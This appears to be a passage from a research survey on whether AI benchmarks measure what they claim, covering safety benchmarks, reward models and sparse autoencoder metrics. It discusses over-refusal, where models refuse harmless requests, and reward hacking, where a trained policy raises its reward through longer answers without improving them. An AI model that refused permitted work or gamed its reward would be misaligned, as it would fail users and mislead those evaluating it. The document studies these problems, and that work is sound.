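Developers of the strongest models rarely publish model sizes, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. The data covered 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks, four of them meant to represent paid work or multi-step tool use. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After the adjustment, the four work and tool-use benchmarks still did not form a factor of their own.

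Zhu then left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted them better than one, reducing the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about 4% of the variation in scores. The advantage held for linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better, so the extra information was not specific to economic work. Some configurations were the same model with different reasoning settings, which may make the 95% interval too narrow.

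Strongly correlated benchmarks can therefore contain more than one kind of information, though perhaps not much. A reasoning score and a knowledge score are nearly interchangeable for choosing between a weak and a strong model, but they are a poor basis for saying that one of two similar models reasons better while the other knows more.

### Refusal and over-refusal

A model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing every request, so researchers created over-refusal benchmarks, which use harmless requests that look dangerous. Desai and colleagues found that models with better refusal scores tended to have worse over-refusal scores, with an average correlation of −0.42. The second trait also helped more for this pair of constructs than for any other, with a gain of 0.062. They concluded that the benchmarks distinguish refusal from over-refusal well.

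The gain of 0.062 is weaker evidence for two traits than it appears. A single trait, caution, could raise one score and lower the other. The formula cannot represent this, because a higher θ always makes a right answer more likely. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores for this reason before comparing them with capability scores, but they do not mention reversing the over-refusal score. The gain may mostly show that the two scores move in opposite directions. Repeating the analysis with one score reversed would show how much a second trait still adds.

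Caution is probably only part of the explanation, because the two rankings share only about 18% of their variation (the square of their correlation). Some models could therefore refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, and an evaluator needs both scores to identify them.

### Agreement that comes from the format

Several bias benchmarks report separate scores for race and gender. If these scores measured racial bias and gender bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the opposite. The average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark than between scores for the same target from different benchmarks. A general tendency towards bias could link race and gender scores, but it should also link scores from different benchmarks,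 so a method effect, meaning an effect of how each benchmark measures bias, is the more likely explanation.

They also tested the effect of format on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which they sorted into multiple choice, free response scored by exact match, and free response scored by an LLM judge. They then regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the two shared a construct and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for construct. When they reduced the formats to two, LLM-judged and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for construct fell to −0.058.

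This comparison cannot separate format from construct very well. In the paper's list of scoring methods, no reasoning or comprehension benchmark uses an LLM judge, while all but one of the refusal benchmarks do, so being scored by an LLM judge nearly coincides with being about refusal. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks also correlate strongly with each other. The regression treats them as different constructs with the same format, so it attributes to format a correlation that general ability could explain.

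The exception is a multiple-choice refusal benchmark from a set called SGBench. It ranked the models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal benchmarks, which suggests that format affects the rankings. But this is a single case, and choosing the safer of two options may be a different skill from refusing a request. A cleaner test would score several reasoning benchmarks with LLM judges and turn several refusal benchmarks into multiple choice.

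Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with Llama 3.3 70B instead of Qwen3-30B as the judge, and no main result changed by more than 0.06. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, but the two judges could still share a bias.

There is some evidence of such a common bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour by 151 people and three LLM judges. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The correlation with the LLM judges' ratings remained after controlling for the length and formatting of answers.

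The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for testing several traits) and appeared for only one of the five traits. It is still a reason for caution when one language model's answers are the criterion for another's. The questionnaire was highly reliable, at 0.93 or above for every trait, but its average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09.

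### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety benchmark can also agree with other benchmarks because it mainly measures capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (about 71%). They calculated the Spearman correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

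| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, rated by LLMs | 0.79 |
| DiscrimEval | Equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
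| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a developer could raise those scores by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents such a gain as progress on safety.

A safety score can be accurate and still correlate highly with capability. If more capable models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, a benchmark should show it. But a high correlation undermines the claim that the developer has done something for safety beyond making the model more capable. Random scores would have a low correlation, so a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out.

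The paper's clearest example is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On the MMLU exam, one calibration metric, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across models, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20.

The Brier score has two parts, one for calibration and one that shrinks as accuracy rises. If we score only a model's confidence in the answer it chooses, a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but its error is 0.09, so it gets a better Brier score. The Brier score can still be a sound way to compare calibration methods on one model, which is how researchers often use it.

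Desai and colleagues found a similar link with newer models, but it was slight on average. For benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the average absolute correlation with capability benchmarks was only 0.04 higher than with benchmarks of other safety properties.

The meaning of a score can also change as models change. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security, and the strong negative correlation in 2024 suggested that it measured dangerous knowledge. In the newer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and refusals counted as wrong answers. A low score can now mean that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it has the knowledge but declines to use it.

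### Does BBQ measure bias or reasoning?

BBQ is a widely used benchmark of social bias. In one item, the passage mentions only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to notice that the information is missing, and both errors lower the accuracy score by the same amount.

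Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy belongs with the bias benchmarks or the reasoning benchmarks. Ignoring the signs of the correlations, they subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks from its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning. The hypothesis came from an earlier factor analysis of other data, which makes the result more convincing than if they had found the pattern by searching their own data.

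However, a positive difference does not show how closely BBQ tracks reasoning. Bias benchmarks barely correlate with one another, so BBQ's average correlation with them was likely to be low whatever it measures. The same test on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, gave differences from −0.62 to −0.52 for three capabilities, which clearly supports its current label.

Ren and colleagues' results cast doubt on the explanation based on the gym item. BBQ accuracy averages ambiguous questions, like the gym item, and disambiguated ones, where the passage gives the answer. In 2024, the correlation with capability was 0.77 for the disambiguated set and −0.37 for the ambiguous set. If the ambiguous questions mainly tested reasoning, more capable models should have done better on them, assuming the two studies scored them comparably. The link with reasoning could instead come from ordinary reading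 comprehension in the disambiguated questions.

Newer models may behave differently. For the race and gender scores, Desai and colleagues had to drop the disambiguated questions because the best models no longer differed much on them. Separate correlations for the ambiguous and disambiguated questions would show which set links BBQ to reasoning.

DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, was closer to knowledge than to bias, with a difference of 0.14 (interval 0.05 to 0.24). In this benchmark, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as education, race and gender, and its score falls when its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about actual income gaps may therefore score worse. For this benchmark, Desai and colleagues chose the hypothesis after seeing the correlations in the same data, so the result needs checking on other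 models.

The BBQ result matters most in practice, because OpenAI reported BBQ accuracy as the only bias benchmark for GPT-5, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A buyer could take high accuracy as evidence of fairness when it partly reflects careful reading. BBQ has a separate bias score, which measures the direction of the errors, but developers report it less often.

### Which correlations to expect

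Calling a correlation too high or too low requires a theory of what it should be, such as Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write down such a network, including the narrow tasks that make up each capability, before they build a benchmark. They would then build a benchmark for each task, combine the scores, and compare the correlations with the theory.

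As a starting point, Freiesleben proposes the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and one general ability at the top. In this theory, broad abilities should correlate with one another, so a strong correlation between reasoning and knowledge counts against the benchmarks only if it is stronger than the theory allows. Desai and colleagues had no such limit to compare their results with.

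Kearns objects to applying a theory of human abilities to language models, which differ from people in how they learn and in how strongly their size predicts their performance. Some evidence supports this objection. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried in 2024 to sort the tasks of a public leaderboard into Cattell–Horn–Carroll abilities, using scores from 591 models, but could not get an acceptable fit.

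Freiesleben accepts that the theory may need changes for language models, but would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their makers have done so little to validate them. That is sensible, but it could let researchers blame the benchmarks for any result that contradicts the theory. They would need to decide in advance which results would count against it.

A more basic objection comes from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores, so no correlation, however large, is enough to establish validity. Freiesleben replies that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and that research on the inner workings of models has so far explained mainly narrow behaviours. If such causes do exist, they should produce the expected correlations, so the validity of a benchmark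 that lacks those correlations is doubtful on either view.

The over-refusal benchmarks show that a useful theory can be very simple. Their makers expected that a model could score well on refusal by being too cautious, and the negative correlation fits this. A theory of bias would first have to define whether treating two groups differently for a relevant reason makes a model more biased or less. DiscrimEval and the difference-awareness benchmark can score such a model in opposite ways, so a near-zero correlation between them is not evidence that either is faulty.

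## Reward model accuracy and what it predicts

Benchmarks of reward models are easier to check than bias benchmarks, which have no agreed outcome to check them against. Developers can measure how well a reward model works in practice. Reward models have two main uses, and the same accuracy score predicts success in one much better than in the other.

### What a reward model is and how benchmarks score it

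A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number, the reward, for an answer to a prompt. The reward should reflect how good people would find the answer. Developers train the model on comparisons in which a person or a program has picked the better of two answers. Most use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the rewards of answers A and B into the probability that someone prefers A:

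P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

If A has a reward of 2.0 and B has 0.5, the formula gives A an 82% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the probability.

Benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of prompts for which the best answer gets the highest reward. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, has two answers per prompt, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six domains, a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow",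 and also tests whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The format probably accounts for part of the drop. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time would pick it out of four answers only about 73% of the time, if its comparisons with the three wrong answers were independent.

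### Choosing an answer and training a model

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. The language model itself does not change. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the answers of a language model, known as the policy, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The policy then writes new answers, and the process repeats. Developers usually maximise

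average reward − λ · KL,

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started, and λ sets the penalty for moving.

Malik and colleagues tested both uses. In the best-of-N test, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven existing benchmarks, and 113 reward models each picked one answer per question. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picked answers. Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the reward model's pick hardly mattered. The 0.87 therefore applies when the candidate answers vary a lot in quality.

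The same language model was trained by reinforcement learning with 17 different reward models. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before this training. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the policy. The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
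|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three matched, but trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on other prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three from another lineage | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the nine matched reward models, accuracy made almost no difference to the trained policy. The most accurate of the 17 reward models was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but the policy trained with it reached only 54.5, barely above where it started. That reward model came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 and differs only in its later training, so even a small difference in lineage can affect the trained policy.

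Across all 17 runs, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.72 between reward model accuracy and the result of reinforcement learning. Without the three reward models trained on reversed preferences, the correlation is about −0.72. For best-of-N, it is 0.91 with those three models and 0.65 without them. Accuracy can therefore identify a broken reward model for either use, but among decent ones, higher accuracy goes with better results only for best-of-N.

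These results come from only five mismatched reward models. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint of each training run, which hides any later decline. The gap remained when they repeated the mismatched models' runs with a weaker KL penalty.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. The three reward models from another lineage scored 88.6 to 89.3 on the original RewardBench, higher than any of the matched ones. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97, yet neither benchmark shows which of the better reward models to train with. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that researchers validate an inference, not a test. Here, the evidence supports inferring best-of-N performance from accuracy, but not inferring the result of training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model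 to their own language model, instead of using the reward model as it is.

### Why reinforcement learning needs more than the right order

Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest reward, whether it leads by 0.01 or 10, so only the order of the rewards matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between rewards matters too. An answer becomes more likely to the extent that its reward exceeds the policy's average, so the policy learns little if all likely answers get nearly the same reward.

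Razin and colleagues measured this with reward variance, the variance of the rewards over the answers the policy is likely to give. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 rank three answers in the same order as 0, 0.5 and 1, but their variance is 2,500 times smaller. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. Multiplying every reward by a constant also changes the variance, so in their experiments they first put all the reward models on the same scale.

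In the main experiment, a high-quality reward model called ArmoRM stood in for human preferences. Razin and colleagues altered its rewards to keep the ranking but shrink the separation between answers. The resulting reward model had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63, ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. They still improved a policy with 2.8 billion parameters faster than the perfectly accurate reward model did. Early in training, an ordinary reward model also worked better than ArmoRM's unaltered rewards, which had a variance of 0.26.

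After one pass through the training prompts, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from six reward models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy is partly a result of the design. The experiment shows that accuracy alone is not enough, but it is weaker evidence of how much variance matters among ordinary reward models.

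Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, true quality levels off sooner and may then fall. In another experiment with publicly available reward models, one had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest rise in reward, but true quality did not rise as much because the model was too inaccurate.

Some reward model errors can help training, even though they lower accuracy just as harmful errors do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre answer is much more likely at the start, training on the true rewards first makes the policy give that answer almost every time, and it can take very long to switch to the best one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre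 answer −1 gets the policy to the best answer sooner.

Shang and colleagues then designed a version of accuracy that excludes errors that are probably harmless, such as a wrong ranking in which the worse answer still gets less than the policy's average reward. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the result of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

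### Which answers and prompts the benchmark uses

The answers in a benchmark come from other language models, but in reinforcement learning the reward model scores the policy's own answers. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained only on other models' answers was 76% accurate on such answers but 59% accurate on the policy's. One trained only on the policy's answers was 63% accurate on other models' answers and 66% accurate on the policy's. Reward models that did well only on other models' answers were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns higher rewards without giving better answers.

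This could be why lineage mattered in the RewardBench 2 experiments, but it is probably not the whole explanation, given the best-of-16 results. The 16 answers came from the language model used to start reinforcement learning, and the reward models from another lineage were the best at choosing among them. They could evidently judge the policy's initial answers, at least on those test questions. Their weakness may come from the size of their reward gaps, the prompts used for training, or answers that the policy produces only later.

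A benchmark closer to the intended use may predict training results better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark on the knowledge, values, safety and language of ten cultures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and tested it on cultural questions. Accuracy on their benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in test results, while accuracy on a translated version of RewardBench explained less than 10%. This is the clearest case in which accuracy predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning. However, the 17 reward models were chosen to vary in their benchmark scores, and a few very poor models can produce a strong correlation, as they did for Malik and colleagues.

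The definition of a correct judgement can also matter. Some reward models write out their reasoning before they choose an answer. *R-Align* (2026) reports that the accuracy of these models' choices correlated at only 0.37 with the results of training, while a score that also checked the reasoning correlated at 0.95. But the accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would have lowered the first correlation in any case.

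*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a large training project, reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better chat model. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its rewards mainly by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

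### Optimising past the peak

Longer answers that earn more reward without being better are a symptom of reward over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Translation systems tuned to score well on COMET have a similar problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect systematically. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted

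best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Best-of-16 reaches a d of only about 1.4, where the gold score is still rising. Best-of-N with few samples therefore stays close to the language model's usual output, while reinforcement learning can keep moving away from it. KL divergence is still a poor way to compare the two methods, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL for the same improvement.

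Random errors in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy's reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any increase in reward is then an increase in quality, so more optimisation still improves quality. A fall requires errors that get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues thought the main cause was answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers. Measuring the proxy's accuracy on ordinary answers would not reveal this problem.

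*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results too.

More recent work relates the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for the largest possible improvement from M comparisons and a KL limit of K:

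improvement ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K), approximately.

A developer should raise the KL limit only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by just 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The rule accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, although for the smallest proxy ln M fitted about as well as its square root. They have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a policy. Both this study and Gao and colleagues' treat a reward model as the truth, so neither captures cases in which people themselves prefer an answer that only looks good.

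### A benchmark said to predict both uses

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) claim in *Personalized RewardBench* that their benchmark predicts performance in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning better than earlier benchmarks of personal preference. Each question has two answers of similar general quality, only one of which meets the particular user's needs. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with at most 0.09 and 0.14 for the earlier benchmarks.

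These correlations come from only six reward models, so a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings with narrow confidence intervals, but those intervals show how precisely each reward model's accuracy was measured on roughly a thousand questions, not what the correlations would be for six other reward models.

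The paper also reports NDCG scores of 0.92 and 0.93 out of 1. NDCG measures how well two rankings agree, giving most weight to the top places. These scores look much better than they are, because a ranking with the best reward model first and the other five in reverse order would score 0.90 by the paper's formula. Personalized RewardBench put the right reward model first for both uses, but the least accurate of the six, at about 54%, came second in both.

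The criterion also favours the new benchmark, because an LLM judge scored the final answers using the same descriptions of users' needs that Ma and colleagues used to build it. The earlier benchmarks used other users and questions. Some of the new benchmark's advantage may therefore come from this overlap in method.

The reinforcement learning runs are hard to interpret. The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters and was trained without a KL penalty to keep it near its starting point. Two of the six trained policies ended with average scores of 0.09 and 0.08, below the untrained model's 0.14. Over-optimisation or unstable training could have caused this, and either might have affected the ranking. A convincing test would need many more reward models, a larger policy and a KL penalty.

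## Quality metrics for sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the concepts a language model represents. Nobody knows what those concepts are, so researchers cannot check directly whether an autoencoder has found them. They also have no outcome comparable to the policy a developer can train to check a reward model, so they rely on proxies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) tested how reliable those proxies are.

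### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. The leading explanation is that the model represents many more concepts than the list has numbers. Under this explanation, each concept is a direction in the space of activations, and only a few concepts are active at a time.

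A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. Researchers call the entries latents. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few active latents:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b,

where d₁ is the direction that belongs to the first latent, and so on, and b is a constant. In the original design, training minimises

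‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|z|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for active latents. Many newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B might have 65,000 latents, with 20 to 200 active on any one word. Training uses no labels, but researchers hope that one latent will respond to legal language, say, and another to expressions of kindness.

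Good reconstruction with few active latents does not guarantee that the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) match meaningful concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one latent for each, and explain nothing. Training an SAE to use few latents can also distort a concept. A latent for words starting with S may respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, because latents for those particular words already encode the first letter and leaving the S latent off reduces the number of active latents.

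### The SAEBench metrics

SAEBench is the standard set of SAE evaluations. Karvonen and colleagues used its eight metrics to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation from smaller subsets of their latents, had slightly worse reconstruction than some designs but scored 30% to 40% better on several other metrics. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited the metrics meant to capture overall quality.

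Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. For the concept "this text is in French", the evaluator finds the k latents whose average activity differs most between French and other texts, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on those latents alone. High accuracy with a small k means the SAE has concentrated the concept in a few latents. The original version uses five datasets. A later version, sae-probes, based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), uses 113 and tunes each probe more carefully.

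Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a probe with a deliberate bias. Suppose that all the doctors in its training texts are men and everyone else is a woman, so the probe can recognise doctors by their gender. The evaluator sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how far this repairs the probe on balanced texts:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy).

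The unbiased accuracy comes from a probe trained on balanced texts. If the biased probe is right 65% of the time, the unbiased probe is right 95% of the time, and removal raises the biased probe's accuracy to 80%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one probe for each of several classes, such as four professions. The evaluator removes the N latents that matter most to one probe and calculates

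TPP = accuracy lost by that probe − average accuracy lost by the others.

If the probe for nurses loses 20 points and the other three lose 4 on average, the score is 0.16. SCR and TPP each use only two datasets.

In the automated interpretation metric, one language model describes what activates a latent, and another uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. The RAVEL metric tests whether transferring latent values between words changes one fact without changing others. For example, after a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

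### Repeated runs on one autoencoder

Chanin ran each metric five times on a single widely used Gemma-2-2B SAE with 65,000 latents. The runs differed only in the random seed, which affects choices such as which examples are sampled, so any difference in scores was noise.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | As a share of the score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
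| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

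The last column shows the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that is significant at the 5% level. It is about 3.93 times the standard deviation. For example, TPP scores of 0.09 and 0.17 could come from equally good SAEs. The noise was 39% of the score when TPP removed ten latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, and 42% in the worst case, when TPP removed five latents from another SAE.

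The percentages make sparse probing look less noisy than it is. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so with one latent only 0.222 of the 0.722 is above chance. The noise is about 4% of that 0.222, which is about the same as for SCR with ten latents. It would be fairer to compare the noise with the differences between SAEs.

### Scores during training

An SAE should generally improve as it trains, so a good metric should rise. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens of ordinary text and scored each at 27 points during training. Sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's overall score rose. SCR and TPP fell with 500 latents removed, which implies that a barely trained SAE is better than a finished one. TPP fell for all four SAEs whenever 50 or more latents were removed. With the standard ten latents removed, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

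A score can fall because the autoencoder has a real defect, not because the metric is flawed. Karvonen and colleagues found that most designs scored worse on spurious correlation removal (SCR) as they gained latents, and suspected that a single concept had split into several narrower ones. If concepts also split during training, a fall in SCR could reflect a real defect. However, removing 500 latents should catch most of the fragments, so splitting is a poor explanation for a fall in SCR when that many are removed.

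### Different and similar autoencoders

The four SAEs were meant to be easy to tell apart. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two used a simpler design called BatchTopK. Within each pair, one had 50 active latents on average and the other had 100. Chanin then trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of subsets used at each training step. This comparison is closer to the ones researchers make when they propose a small improvement. Each variant had three training runs with different seeds.

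Different metrics' rankings of the very different SAEs were moderately correlated, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 between pairs of metrics. For the similar SAEs, the average was 0.08. Even within sparse probing, the rankings with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4.

Noise alone could produce this pattern. Suppose two metrics each measure true quality plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If quality has a standard deviation of 3 across the SAEs, the metrics correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If it has a standard deviation of 0.5, they correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, although neither metric has changed. So agreement on very different SAEs is no evidence that the metrics can rank similar ones.

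Even the 0.44 may overstate how well the metrics track a common quality. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of the metrics depend strongly on the number of active latents. That number differed between the SAEs in this group, so it may partly explain why the metrics rank them similarly. Many of the metrics are also versions of one metric with different settings. Both averages are imprecise because each ranking contains only four SAEs.

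Across the three training runs, the variant accounted for 9% of the variation in SCR with ten latents, the training seed for 45%, and changes between checkpoints for the rest. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL's overall score. For nine scores, each seed produced a different winner. Chanin notes that this would happen 38% of the time if winners were picked at random, so the count adds little evidence.

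A paper that reports a 5% gain in SCR from a new penalty, with one training run per design, gives almost no reason to prefer the new design. A gain must be about 18% to stand out from evaluation noise alone, and differences between training runs raise that threshold. The 30% to 40% advantage of Matryoshka SAEs exceeds the threshold for evaluation noise, but it did not appear when Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs for a smaller language model, Pythia-160M. Whether SCR measures the right thing is a separate problem.

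### Autoencoders with known quality

Chanin checked the metrics against a known truth by using artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). A program builds each activation by adding up a few of 16,384 known directions, or features, in a space of 768 dimensions. Some features are common and most are rare. About two thirds form trees, in which, for example, "golden retriever" could be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" could not be active together. The SAEs receive only the finished activations.

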